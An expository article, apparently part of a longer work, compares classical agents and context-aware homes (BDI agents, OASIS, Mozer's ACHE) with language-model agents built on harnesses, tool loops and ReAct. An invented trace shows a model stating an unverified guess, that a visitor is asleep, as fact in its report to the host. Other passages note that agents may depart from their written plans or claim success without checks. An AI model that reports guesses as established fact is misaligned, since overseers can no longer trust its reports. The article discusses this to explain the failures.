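# Language-model agents and context-aware computing: what is new compared with earlier autonomous agents

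## Agents and context-aware systems before language models

In computer science, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them over time in pursuit of goals. The surroundings may be a file system, the airspace around an airport or somebody's living room, and the system's designers usually set the goals. Research on software agents began to grow rapidly in the late 1980s. A related field, context-aware computing, developed in the early 1990s. It deals with devices and buildings that adapt to their users, such as a telephone exchange that forwards a call to the room the person is in, or a heating controller that warms only the rooms somebody is likely to enter.

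Since about 2022, developers have often built both agents and context-aware systems around a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to produce more text. In a language-model agent, the model receives a description of the situation, writes a plan in ordinary words and chooses the next action, usually through a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out. Researchers disagree about how much of this is new. Some see familiar agents with a new component, some see a new kind of agent, and others hold that the new systems still lack parts that an agent needs. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what the older systems could do and how much of it people had to specify in advance.

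### What counts as an agent

Researchers never fully agreed on a definition of "agent". *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) compared ten definitions and found that one of the loosest, from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, could cover every program if any input counts as sensing and any output as acting. Under the paper's own, stricter definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, follows its own agenda (which a designer may have given it), and acts in a way that affects what it will sense later.

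That last condition rules out many ordinary programs. A payroll program is not an agent, because its payslips don't normally change what it takes in next and it does nothing between runs. A spell checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects text as a person types might pass. A thermostat meets every condition, because it senses the temperature and switches the boiler, which changes the temperature it senses next. Franklin and Graesser accept this odd result and concede that their class is probably too large to be useful without further requirements, such as learning or communication. They also tie agency to a particular environment, so a robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent when the lights go out.

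Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, list four properties of an agent. Autonomy means the system operates without direct intervention by people or other programs and has some control over its actions and internal state. Reactivity means it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time. Proactiveness means it takes the initiative towards a goal instead of only responding to events. Social ability means it interacts with other agents and possibly with people. Researchers devised formal message languages for this interaction. A thermostat does not qualify as an agent by this standard because it takes no initiative and exchanges no messages. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that cooperate or compete in a shared environment.

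Wooldridge and Jennings call this the weak notion of agency. They observe that many AI researchers use "agent" in a stronger sense, for a system that its builders describe, or even program, in terms normally reserved for people, such as belief, intention and obligation. To show that such descriptions can be silly, they cite the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who pointed out that one can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description is useless because everyone already has a simpler account of how a switch works. Mental vocabulary becomes useful only when a mechanism is too complicated to reason about directly.

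### One turn of a BDI agent

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that implements that vocabulary literally, with explicit beliefs (what it currently holds to be the case), desires (its goals) and intentions (the goals it has committed to). According to the survey *BDI Agent Architectures*, the model was the basis for much of the research on autonomous-agent designs over thirty years. It is based philosophically on Michael Bratman's 1987 argument that an intention has its own role in practical reasoning and does not reduce to a belief plus a desire.

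*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) gives a practical reason for a program to store its intentions. Suppose a program must schedule aircraft landings while the wind keeps changing. If it recomputes the landing order after every wind reading, the wind may shift again before it finishes. If it never revises the order, it will eventually direct aircraft by a schedule that no longer works. The program should therefore reconsider its choice only when something significant changes, and it needs to store that choice as an intention in the meantime.

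Suppose that one agent is responsible for one arriving aircraft, and that the agent in charge of the landing order has just assigned it a later landing time. One turn of the cycle then runs roughly like this:

1. The agent updates its beliefs with the new landing time and the latest wind reading. In the working systems beliefs are bare facts about the present, with no "either this or that" and no "if this, then that".
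2. It considers its options. The new landing time sits in a queue of events, and the interpreter (the program that runs the loop) searches a library of plans for those whose trigger matches the event and whose precondition holds at the moment. Say that it finds slowing down, flying a longer path and holding.
3. It commits. A deliberation procedure selects slowing down and adds it to the stored intentions.
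4. It unfolds the chosen plan. Every plan has a body that lists actions and subgoals, and a subgoal sends the interpreter back to the library for another plan, which it stacks on top of the first.
5. It acts, by carrying out one elementary step such as requesting a lower speed, and then collects whatever events have occurred in the meantime.
6. It drops the goals it has achieved and those it can no longer achieve. Everything else carries over into the next turn.

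Rao and Georgeff's published loop is slightly more compact. It has no separate line for updating beliefs because this happens after each act of sensing. Its options are already plans, so considering options and choosing a plan are largely one operation.

The designer chooses how firmly the agent keeps its commitments in the last step. A blindly committed agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitment. A single-minded agent lets its beliefs change and gives up a commitment when they require it. An open-minded agent also gives up a commitment when a change in its desires requires it.

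Rao and Georgeff describe how this design was used in OASIS, an air-traffic system with up to seventy or eighty agents working at once. Each arriving aircraft had its own agent, and shared agents handled sequencing, wind modelling, coordination and trajectory checking. The sequencing agent was single-minded: it kept to a landing order until every aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed that the next one could make its slot. If the wind changed but every slot was still reachable, the agent did not recalculate the order, though classical decision theory would have required it to. In 1995 OASIS was still in parallel trials at Sydney airport on live radar data. The paper gives no figures for how well it sequenced aircraft, so it is better evidence that the design could run at that scale than that it ran well.

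Such an agent's competence depends largely on its plan library. The aircraft agents in OASIS had plans only for the most fuel-efficient trajectories. An aircraft might also meet its landing time by flying low at full speed, but no agent could consider this because nobody had put it in the library. Rao and Georgeff reasonably count the library as a strength, because a user can start with plans for the essential situations and add more specific ones while debugging, without changing the old ones. When plans replaced FORTRAN rules in an air-combat simulator, the time needed to change a tactic fell from two months to less than a day. Rao and Georgeff also wanted the formal theory so that designers could verify some of an agent's behaviour mathematically. The BDI design made hand-written knowledge far easier to maintain, but somebody still had to foresee each kind of situation and write a plan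 for it.

### From sensor reading to action

While agent researchers worked on goals and commitment, another community was trying to move computing beyond the desktop. Mark Weiser's 1991 article gave this work one of its names, ubiquitous computing. Dourish lists several others, including pervasive computing and context-aware computing, and remarks that their central ideas are largely the same. Pervasive computing, the term used here, means computing built into everyday rooms, objects and wearables. Abowd, Dey and colleagues (1997), in *Context-awareness in wearable and ubiquitous computing*, describe the shared aim as breaking with the desktop and making services as mobile as their users. Unlike a computer on an office desk, one carried in a pocket or built into a wall often needs to detect where it is and who else is in the room.

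Schilit and Theimer introduced the term "context-aware" in 1994 for software that adapts to where it is used, to the people and objects nearby, and to changes in these over time. In 1999, Dey and Abowd objected in *Towards a Better Understanding of Context and Context-Awareness* that definitions that list examples don't help with anything not on the list. They defined context as any information that helps to describe the situation of a person, place or object relevant to the interaction between a user and an application, including the user and the application themselves. In their example, someone is adding up weights in a spreadsheet. The user's country is context because it determines whether the total should appear in pounds or kilograms, but the presence of other people in the room is not, because it doesn't affect the task.

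Dey and Abowd also broadened "context-aware" to cover any system that uses context to give people information or services relevant to their task, including a device that only displays the user's location. A narrower definition, a system that senses context and adapts its behaviour to it, is more useful for describing a house that acts unprompted.

The Olivetti Active Badge of 1992, which Dey and Abowd report is generally agreed to be the starting point of context-aware computing, forwarded telephone calls to the room the recipient was in. A sensor picked up a signal from a badge, which supplied only a number and a time. Software turned this reading into a statement about the world, such as "Anna is in room 12". A rule linked statements of that type to an action, in this case sending Anna's calls to the telephone in her current room, and the exchange then rang that telephone. Nearly every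 context-aware system of the period followed the same sequence of raw reading, interpreted situation, rule and action, though the interpretation and rules could be elaborate.

Dey and Abowd put most of their engineering into the layers between the sensors and the rules that act on context. In their architecture, a component called a context widget supplies one type of information, such as location, in a standard form, so an application gets the same kind of answer whether the reading came from a badge or a camera. A context server then gathers everything known about one person or place. Dey later added a layer called a situation, in *Understanding and Using Context*, meant to give application designers more support. The rules remained simple if-then statements, usually called context-triggered actions, that fired when the right combination of context occurred.

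Dey and Abowd acknowledge that the software in a context-aware system does not understand why a person is doing something. They describe a handheld tour guide that displays information about a site as its user walks up to it. The guide detects the approach, but the designer decided in advance that an approach means interest and encoded that as a rule. The guide will therefore describe a statue even to a visitor who walked up to it to get out of the rain. Some critics doubted that software could ever infer what people intend.

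### A visitor asleep on the sofa

In an invented example, an older relative is staying with a household for a few days in winter. At about half past nine one evening, she falls asleep on the living-room sofa with the ceiling lights at full brightness and the heating due to switch off at ten. Anyone who walked in would know to dim the lights without turning them off, so that she can find her way if she wakes in an unfamiliar room, to keep the heating on, and perhaps to fetch a blanket. What would the designer of a context-aware house have had to put in place for the house to manage the lights and the heating?

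The designer first chooses the sensors. The obvious one, a motion detector, gives the same reading for a sleeping person as for an empty room. If the house has no other sensors and follows the common rule that a room needs no light after twenty minutes without movement, the visitor will be left in the dark, and the heating will go off at ten as on any other night. So the designer adds a pressure pad to the sofa, along with a light sensor, a room thermometer and a link that lets the software read and override the heating timer.

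The readings then need an interpretation. No domestic sensor of this kind reports "asleep", so the designer has to build that out of things the sensors do report, and then attach actions to it. A workable set of rules might be:

- If something is pressing on the sofa pad, the motion detector has registered nothing for fifteen minutes and the time is after eight in the evening, mark the living room as "someone asleep".
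- If someone is asleep and the ceiling lights are above a fifth of full brightness, dim them to a fifth over one minute.
- If someone is asleep, ignore the ten o'clock switch-off and hold the room at 20 degrees.
- If the pressure on the pad ends, treat the person as awake, raise the lights a little and return the heating to its timer.

The designer must also rank these rules above the older ones for empty rooms and energy saving, or the two sets will send conflicting commands to the same lamp. Every number in the list is a guess about how people behave. Someone who reads quietly for fifteen minutes meets the definition of sleep, so the system dims the light. A heavy suitcase on the sofa also meets the definition, so the system keeps the room warm all night.

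A BDI version needs the same knowledge in a different form. The belief that someone is asleep would trigger a plan, with bright lights as its precondition. The plan would dim the lights and set a subgoal of keeping the room warm, which the agent would keep until the visitor woke or the heating proved unable to meet it. This improves on loose rules because the agent keeps its goal after a setback. If the dimmer fails, the agent can look in its plan library for another way to lower the light, such as switching off the ceiling lamps and turning on the one in the corner, provided that somebody wrote such a plan.

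Nobody planned for the visitor to fall. If she slides off the sofa at eleven and lies hurt on the floor, the pressure on the pad ends. Under the fourth rule, this means she has woken up and left the sofa, so the system raises the lights a little and returns the heating to its timer, which switched off an hour ago. Each component has worked as specified, and nothing in the system marks the case as unfamiliar, because the readings fit an existing rule. The designer can add a rule for falls once somebody has thought of them, and then another for when the family dog gets off the sofa at the same hour.

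### A house that learned from its occupants

*The Neural Network House* (Mozer, 1998) describes an attempt to do without rule-writing. The house, a former schoolhouse from 1905 near Boulder, Colorado, had a control system that was meant to essentially program itself by observing its residents. Mozer called the system ACHE, for adaptive control of home environments.

In every room, ACHE sensed the state of the lights and fans, the thermostat setting, brightness, temperature, sound level, motion, and whether each door and window was open. For the whole house, it received the water heater's temperature, energy use and outflow, the furnace's energy use, the outdoor temperature and sunlight, gas and electricity prices, and the date and time. It could operate 22 banks of lights, six ceiling fans, two electric space heaters, the water heater, the gas furnace and loudspeakers.

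Mozer wanted comfort and low energy bills at once, and either alone is trivial: keep the house at 70 degrees Fahrenheit for ever, or turn everything off. He therefore put both into a single cost, measured in dollars, and had ACHE look for the way of running the house that made the expected average cost smallest:

$$J(t_0) = E\left[\lim_{K\to\infty} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{t=t_0+1}^{t_0+K} \big(d(x_t) + e(u_t)\big)\right]$$

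Here $x_t$ is the state of the house at time $t$ and $u_t$ is what the controller does at that time. The term $e(u_t)$ is the cost of the energy used, and $d(x_t)$ is the cost of discomfort, which is harder to price. Mozer treated every manual correction, such as turning up a light or changing the thermostat, as a sign that ACHE had made a mistake, and used a "misery-to-dollars" conversion factor to put a price on the discomfort. One way of setting the factor used an estimate of the productivity people lose when the house is not set as they want. Another adjusted it over several months according to what the occupants were willing to pay for gas and electricity.

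The lighting controller is the simplest example of this learning. The first time somebody enters a room, ACHE leaves the light off, on the default assumption that the person has no preference. If the person switches it on, ACHE counts that against leaving the light off and selects the lowest brightness next time. If the person turns it up, ACHE selects the next level on the following visit. It finds the dimmest setting the occupant will tolerate within three or four visits. It also occasionally tries a setting dimmer than the one it has learned, and gradually adopts that setting if nobody objects.

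The heating controller was more elaborate. It used neural networks, programs that adjust many numerical weights until their output fits past examples, to forecast such things as which rooms would be occupied over the next few hours. One component then set a target temperature, and another worked out how to reach it with the available heaters. *The Neurothermostat* (Mozer and co-authors, 1996) compared the heating controller with three conventional policies in simulation and found reliably lower costs, on both artificial occupancy patterns and records from a real home. By 1998 the lighting controller had run in the house itself, but Mozer still said the main open question was whether people's habits are regular enough for such a system to exploit.

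Mozer's house would at first handle the sleeping visitor better than the crude motion rule does. To allow for people who sit still, its occupancy model kept a room marked as occupied after movement stopped, unless movement appeared in an adjacent zone that had been empty. That is a clever rule for someone living alone. But if the visitor's host gets up from the armchair and goes to the kitchen, the detectors register stillness in the living room and movement in a previously empty room next door, just as they would if the last person had left. Under the rule as Mozer summarises it, the living room is then marked as empty with the visitor still in it.

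A more serious problem is that ACHE detected discomfort only when someone adjusted a control, which a sleeping guest doesn't do. If the controller had been trying a dimmer setting that evening, it would have counted her inaction as acceptance. She needs dimmer light, so the lighting would have been right by luck. But she could also be cold for two hours without increasing the total cost. No sensor identified who was in a room, so ACHE would apply to her whatever it had learned about the residents at half past nine. Mozer planned for a change of occupants by confining knowledge of their preferences to the component that set the targets, so that only this component would have to relearn. But relearning takes repeated visits to a room and repeated adjustments, and a guest who stays three nights and sleeps through one evening provides very few of either.

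In *Managing Adaptive Versatile Environments*, Youngblood, Cook and Holder describe the MavHome project, which combined agents with context-aware computing by treating the home as an intelligent agent. They report that it reduced how often the inhabitant had to operate devices, both in simulation and in working environments. The architecture they present supports only a single inhabitant.

### What these systems cost to build

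Mozer argued that automated homes had never caught on, half a century after the industry first promised them, because someone has to program them. The software must fit a particular house and family, and it must change whenever the family's life does. Some commercial systems relied on technicians to keep the software up to date, which was costly. Mozer also noted that people found even a set-back thermostat very hard to operate, though it only needs a few temperatures for different times of day. The sofa rules above are more complicated than that.

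Learning removed some of the rules but required other work. Mozer laid nearly five miles of low-voltage cable in his house to collect the sensor data, which was practical only because the building was being completely renovated. He also had to replicate the basic architecture for lighting, air heating, water heating and ventilation. Dey and Abowd's context widgets addressed part of this problem, since an application written to use a location widget keeps working when the sensors behind it change. But someone still has to write the widget for each new kind of sensor and decide what its readings mean.

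Limited sensing also restricted how far the systems could adapt. Dey and Abowd tabulated the context-aware applications of the 1990s and found that many used location and identity but few used activity, meaning what the person is doing. A system can read location and identity from a badge, but it usually has to infer activity. The house in the example has to detect sleep, which is an activity, so it depends most on the kind of context that designers had least often managed to supply. Nearly a decade later, in *Context-Awareness and Mobile Devices*, Dey and Häkkilä (2008) pointed to solutions for some of the difficulties of building such applications, but reported that people still had trouble using and adopting them.

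## How an agent built on a language model works

In the example of the sleeping visitor, someone had to write every rule before she arrived, including the one that dims the lights when the sofa pad is pressed. An agent built on a language model works without such a rule. The designer describes the devices in words and passes their readings to the model as text, and the model produces a command that ordinary software carries out.

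### The model and its harness

A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. *Towards Pervasive Distributed Agentic Generative AI* (Molinari and Ciravegna, 2025) describes how the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one and adds it to the sequence, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. A page of text takes hundreds of these steps. What the model writes about everyday subjects such as sofas, sleep or older relatives comes from patterns in its training text, which are stored in billions of numerical weights.

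On its own, a language model only produces output. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that it cannot edit a file, run a test or remember yesterday's session. Engineers call the software that adds these abilities the harness. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as the language model plus the harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model receives, which tools it may call, where the system stores information between steps, how it recovers from failures and when it may stop.

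de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, argues that a harness needs four parts, and considers what is left when one is missing. Without a loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, it can neither sense nor change anything outside the model. Without some management of the input, the results of earlier steps pile up and the model's output gets worse. Without control mechanisms, meaning limits and checks that don't depend on the model's obedience, nobody can tell whether the agent did what its final report claims. The last requirement is really one of good engineering. A model with a loop and tools acts on its surroundings whether or not anyone checks the result, so it would still count as an agent by Franklin and Graesser's definition.

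### The loop

Reduced to its essentials, the harness runs a program like this:

```
input = instructions + tool descriptions + stored notes + request or event

repeat:
    output = model(input)        # some reasoning, then a tool call or a final message
    add output to input
    if output has no tool call:
        stop
    result = run(tool call)      # ordinary software does this
    add result to input
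    if input is nearly too long:
        shorten input
    if the step limit is reached:
        stop
```

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) documents the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On each turn of the loop, the model produces either a message for the user or a tool call. A tool call is text that names a tool and gives the values to use, in a fixed format that the harness can parse. The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the model's input and calls the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

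The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call. This message may be an answer, a report that the work is complete, or a question for the user. Unless the harness contains a separate check, the loop ends without any verification that the agent reached its goal.

The model retains nothing between passes, so Codex resends the entire history each time. The process broadly resembles the BDI cycle, except that the model predicts text where a BDI agent would search a plan library.

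### What the model receives

The input begins with instructions. Codex labels every item in the input by its level of authority, from system (the highest) through developer and user to assistant (the model's own earlier messages). *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes another harness that builds its opening instructions from separate blocks for the agent's identity, saved memory, advice on each tool, facts about the machine it runs on, rules of behaviour and special skills.

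The identity block often assigns the agent a role, which Molinari and Ciravegna call its profile. Their example is a research system whose instructions cast the model as an ambitious doctoral student eager to publish. A profile can affect the agent's decisions as well as its tone, because it stays in the input while the model plans, selects memories and picks actions. An agent described as risk-averse, for example, might favour plans with a more certain outcome.

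Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, warns against making an agent's instructions too detailed or too vague. Some engineers write long chains of if-then logic, which are brittle and hard to maintain, like the sofa rules. Others write advice too vague to guide the model.

The model also receives tools as descriptions. Codex's example of a weather tool has a name, a one-line description, and two required values, latitude and longitude. The model chooses a tool based on this text, so a badly worded description can cause a wrong action even when the tool works correctly. Anthropic reports that oversized sets of tools with overlapping functions are one of the most common causes of failure. It suggests checking whether a human engineer can say which tool fits a situation, because if not, the agent can't be expected to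 either. Shared protocols now let many agents use the same tool.

Many current models accept images or sound as well as text. Molinari and Ciravegna explain that such a model converts patches of an image or snippets of audio into lists of numbers of the same form as those it uses for words, then processes them all together. In the house, the agent could send the model a picture of the sofa instead of inferring sleep from a pressure pad, as the older design had to. This would also bring new errors. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, list known problems with particular systems: advertisements and pop-ups distract an agent that browses by screenshot, another system gives the wrong screen position for small buttons, and a voice system has trouble when people interrupt it.

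### The context window and stored memory

All of this has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can use in one call, counting input and output. Engineers often call the contents of the window "context". Dey and Abowd use the word differently. The fact that the visitor is cold is context in their sense even if it never enters the window.

Besides limited space, Anthropic describes a problem sometimes called context rot, in which a model gradually recalls details less reliably as its context window fills. This happens partly because the model relates every token to every other, so *n* tokens produce *n*² pairs. Increasing an input from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens raises the number of pairs from a million to a hundred million. Models also see fewer long sequences than short ones in training.

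When the input approaches the limit, a harness can compact it by replacing the history with a shorter version. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the model summarise the history, then continues with the summary and the five most recently opened files. The summary may omit a detail that matters later, so some agents also write notes to a file and load them when needed. Anthropic reports that a Claude model playing Pokémon used notes to keep counts and maps over thousands of game steps without being told how to organise them.

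Stored memory works on the same principle over longer periods. In Molinari and Ciravegna's account, a memory module writes selected information to storage, retrieves it when it may be useful, and sometimes condenses several memories into a more general one. Retrieval commonly favours memories that are recent, important and relevant to the current situation. To find relevant memories quickly, the module can convert each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then look for the lists closest to the current query's list. In a different approach described by Anthropic, the agent holds only references, such as file names, and the model calls a search tool when it needs the contents. This is slower, but the agent works from the current version of the file.

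A memory affects the model only when its text is in the context window. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, contrast this with older knowledge-based systems, which had an operation called Tell for adding a fact permanently. If a user tells a language model that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use that fact in the current session, but its weights don't change and the next user gets the old answer. Changing the weights requires further training, which is slow and expensive.

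### Planning with and without feedback

An agent that plans without feedback writes all its steps at the start and carries them out in order, whatever happens. Molinari and Ciravegna consider this suitable for simpler tasks. An agent that plans with feedback revises its plan as results arrive from tools, people or another model that criticises its work. Codex includes a tool for updating a written plan, so the plan is part of the input text.

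Some agents develop a single sequence of steps, while others generate several possible continuations and compare them before choosing. A designer can also use the model only to translate a request in ordinary language into a formal planning problem. A conventional planning program, built to search for valid sequences of steps, then solves the problem.

### ReAct, and why reasoning and action alternate

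The practice of alternating written reasoning with actions goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. Researchers already had models that reasoned step by step but could look nothing up, a method called chain of thought, and models that produced actions without writing any reasoning. ReAct combined the two by enlarging the set of things the agent could do at each step:

$$\hat{A} = A \cup \mathcal{L}$$

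Here $A$ is the set of ordinary actions, such as opening a drawer, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all possible pieces of language. An action from $\mathcal{L}$, which Yao and colleagues call a thought, adds text to the model's input without changing the environment. That text can influence what the model produces next. A thought might split a goal into parts, record which parts are finished, or list likely places to find a lamp in a house.

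The experiments used PaLM-540B, a Google model, without any further training. The prompt contained a few human-written examples, each showing thoughts, actions and results. One test, ALFWorld, is a simulated household described in text, where the agent does tasks such as finding a paper and examining it under a desk lamp. On 134 unseen tasks, the agent succeeded 71% of the time with the best ReAct prompt and 45% with the best prompt that left out the thoughts. The choice of examples mattered a good deal, since the average over six ReAct prompts was 57%. The best result was 53% when the thoughts did little more than restate the situation and what remained to be done, so freer reasoning seemed to help.

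Combining reasoning with actions didn't always work better than reasoning alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, ReAct answered 27.4% exactly right, compared with 29.4% for chain of thought alone. In a sample of wrong answers, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. ReAct's failures more often came from bad reasoning, and sometimes it got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

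*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputed the explanation for the gains. In its experiments, performance depended mainly on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, and even replacing words with synonyms could reduce it. Neither the alternation of reasoning and action nor the content of the thoughts was responsible for the gains. This is a serious objection to the claim that ReAct prompts made models better at planning. It is a weaker objection to the loop itself, which later developers kept while relying less on a handful of examples.

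### Training on whole tasks

As an alternative to prompting, Yao and colleagues had already trained smaller models to reproduce 3,000 ReAct runs that had ended in correct answers. After this training, a model with 8 billion weights did better on HotpotQA than a model with 62 billion weights using any of the prompting methods. As a further step, they suggested reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

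That step has since become common. Developers typically begin with a round of training on example solutions, as *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) describes, and then let the model attempt long tasks with working tools. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) gives a standard form of the objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \operatorname{mean}_{q,\,y}\ R(y)$$

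The model receives a question $q$ from a training collection and uses a set of tools to answer it. Its attempt $y$ is the sequence of actions and results, in the ReAct pattern, ending with a final answer. The reward $R(y)$ depends on whether that answer is correct. Training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to maximize the average reward over questions and attempts.

The reward applies to the whole attempt. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier training on human preferences often treated each response as a separate case. Under the formula above, looking something up earns no reward by itself, but training can still strengthen the habit if attempts that include it tend to succeed. Some developers also reward intermediate steps, according to *SENTINEL* (2026).

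The method works best where software can check the outcome, for example by comparing an answer with a known one or by running a program's tests. There is no such check for a visitor's comfort, which was also a problem for Mozer's house.

Developers now also design models for agent work from the start. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) names two from 2025, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2, and finds that existing models can still call tools incoherently or use results poorly in long interactions. Many recent models also generate reasoning before they act, even when given no examples of how to reason. Arunkumar and colleagues report that developers can set how much of this reasoning some models do.

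*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* describes some leading models that developers train using a specific harness, which ties the model more closely to that harness. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) argues that models and harnesses still develop largely independently, and that harnesses change much faster. It adds that updating the harness can fundamentally alter an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same. On either account, a test result applies to a particular combination of model and harness, and may not hold if either one changes.

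### The visitor on the sofa again

The following trace is illustrative: all of its text is invented, and a real model might respond differently. The house has the same sensors as before, and the harness calls the model whenever a lit room has had no movement for fifteen minutes. At 21:35, the model receives this input:

```
INSTRUCTIONS
Control the lights and heating in this family house. Keep people comfortable,
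avoid wasting energy, and do not wake anyone who is asleep.

TOOLS
read_room(room)                       current sensor readings for a room
search_notes(words)                   saved notes about the household
set_lights(room, percent, seconds)    change the brightness gradually
hold_heating(room, degrees, until)    override the heating timer

EVENT
21:35. Living room: no movement for 15 minutes. Ceiling lights at 100%.
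Heating switches off at 22:00.
```

The loop then runs five times. Each row shows only the newest text, but the model receives everything above it as well.

| Pass | Newest text in the input | Reasoning the model generates | Tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The event above | The room may be empty, or someone may be sitting still. Check before switching anything off. | `read_room("living room")` |
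| 2 | Sofa pad pressed since 20:50. Last movement 21:20. Temperature 20 degrees. | Something is on the sofa, probably a person. See who is in the house. | `search_notes("guests this week")` |
| 3 | Aunt Ruth, 79, is staying until Sunday. She likes a light left on at night. | Ruth is asleep on the sofa. Dim the lights but leave them on, and keep the room warm until morning. | `set_lights("living room", 20, 60)` and `hold_heating("living room", 20, "07:00")` |
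| 4 | Lights: done. Heating: refused, the longest override is two hours. | Use the longest override available. | `hold_heating("living room", 20, "23:35")` |
| 5 | Heating: done. | Nothing more to do for now. | None. The model writes a final message to the host: "Ruth is asleep on the sofa. The lights are low and the heating will stay on until 23:35. She may want a blanket." |

The wrong inference could enter at the third pass. The pad measures only pressure, the detector has registered no movement, and the note records only that Ruth is staying in the house. None of this establishes that Ruth is on the sofa or that anyone is asleep. The input would be identical if the host were reading quietly on the sofa. But once the model has written that Ruth is asleep, that sentence stays in the input alongside the real readings, and the final message presents it as fact. The designer could add an instruction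 to ask the host when in doubt, but this would help only if the model expressed some doubt at that point.

The fourth pass shows the benefit of planning with feedback. After the refusal, the model tries a shorter override, although nobody wrote a rule for that case. An agent that carried out a fixed plan would have ignored the refusal, and the heating would have gone off at ten.

The loop stops after the fifth pass, and the model does nothing until the harness calls it again. If Ruth falls at eleven, the pad will register the change, but the model will receive it only if the designer has set up the system to start a new run when the pad is released. Although the designer no longer has to write the response to each situation, they still have to decide which events should start a run.

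### The same parts in a BDI agent

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) matches the two designs part by part. Beliefs correspond to the agent's memory and its record of the world, desires to its goals and constraints, and intentions to its active plans and tool calls. The matching parts do similar jobs but are stored very differently. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a robot whose program has one set for beliefs, one for goals and a library of plan templates, and a programmer can open and read any of them. In the trace, the goal of keeping people comfortable, the temperature reading and the guess about Ruth are all in the same run of text.

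The text a language-model agent works with is easy to read, but the general knowledge behind its actions is hard to inspect. Bădică and colleagues call the language model a black box and older knowledge-based systems a glass box, because a developer could trace each step of the older systems' reasoning. Some of the agent's working record is also hidden. In Codex, the model's reasoning comes back as a readable summary with an encrypted block, which the harness returns to OpenAI's servers at the next call. Compaction also produces an encrypted item.

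A language model may write a readable plan and then, one step later, produce an action that departs from it, whereas a BDI interpreter carries out the plan it has stored. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* therefore recommends that the model only draft plans, and that the surrounding program adopt, monitor and revise them under explicit rules.

| Part | Where a BDI agent holds it | Can a programmer inspect it? | Where a language-model agent holds it | Can a programmer inspect it? |
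|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Plan library and rules | Yes, line by line | Model weights, with additions from instructions and stored notes | Instructions and notes, yes; the weights are not in readable form |
| Current facts | Set of beliefs | Yes | Readings, retrieved notes and the model's own earlier statements, all in the context window | Mostly, apart from encrypted items |
| Goals | Set of goals | Yes | Instructions and requests in ordinary language, together with the effects of training on the weights | The text, yes; the effects of training, not directly |
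| Plans | Templates in the library, and intentions once adopted | Yes | Text that the model generates during the run, sometimes saved in a file | Yes, where the text is available, but the next action may not follow it |
| Choice of the next action | Interpreter that matches plans to events | Yes | The model's prediction | The input and output, yes; the computation between them, not in readable form |

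## The view that these are familiar agents with a new component

If the parts of a BDI agent and a language-model agent match so closely, the newer systems may not need a new name. In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) argues that "agentic AI", a term popular in industry, is a rebranding of what computer scientists already called intelligent agents, and that "multiagentic" systems are simply multi-agent systems. Bădică and colleagues agree, calling the terms buzzwords and attributing the difference mainly to historical context, new technology and branding.

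The complaint is partly about words. Botti traces "agentic" to psychology, where Albert Bandura used it in 1986 for people's capacity to act intentionally and control their own lives, and he points out that "agentic AI agents" is redundant. He also worries that developers who believe the subject began in 2023 won't look up earlier work and may spend years on problems that others have already partly solved.

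### The argument

Botti starts from a simple diagram of an agent. Perceptions come in from the environment, actions go out to it, and between them is a box with a question mark. The box stands for whatever technique the designer uses to get from perceptions to actions, and he lists planning and language models among the candidates. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A system is an agent if it perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals, whatever technique it uses to choose its actions.
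2. The systems sold as agentic AI do this. They take a goal, choose a next step, carry it out with a tool and monitor the result.
3. They differ from earlier agents because a language model now does much of the choosing.
4. A new technique for choosing actions does not make a new kind of system.
5. So these systems are intelligent agents, groups of them are multi-agent systems, and what researchers learned about the older ones applies to the newer ones.

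The classification follows almost directly from the definition in step 1, so it is hard to dispute but not very informative, since a thermostat also meets that definition. For someone building a system, it matters much more whether the earlier results still apply, which no definition can determine.

One of Botti's examples comes from an IBM article that illustrates agentic AI with a smart-home energy system. The system takes the owner's goal of saving energy and coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, the lights and the appliances. Botti argues that this is a multi-agent control system, which researchers have already covered well. He is clearly right about this example, since nothing in the description requires a language model.

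### Planning, memory and coordination

Many developers build agents with frameworks, which are kits of ready-made software parts. In a common design, one language model acts as a planner and divides the task among "executor" agents, which report back. Botti recognises this as hierarchical task planning. He also finds ReAct similar to earlier planning systems, which had internal reasoning steps as well as external actions.

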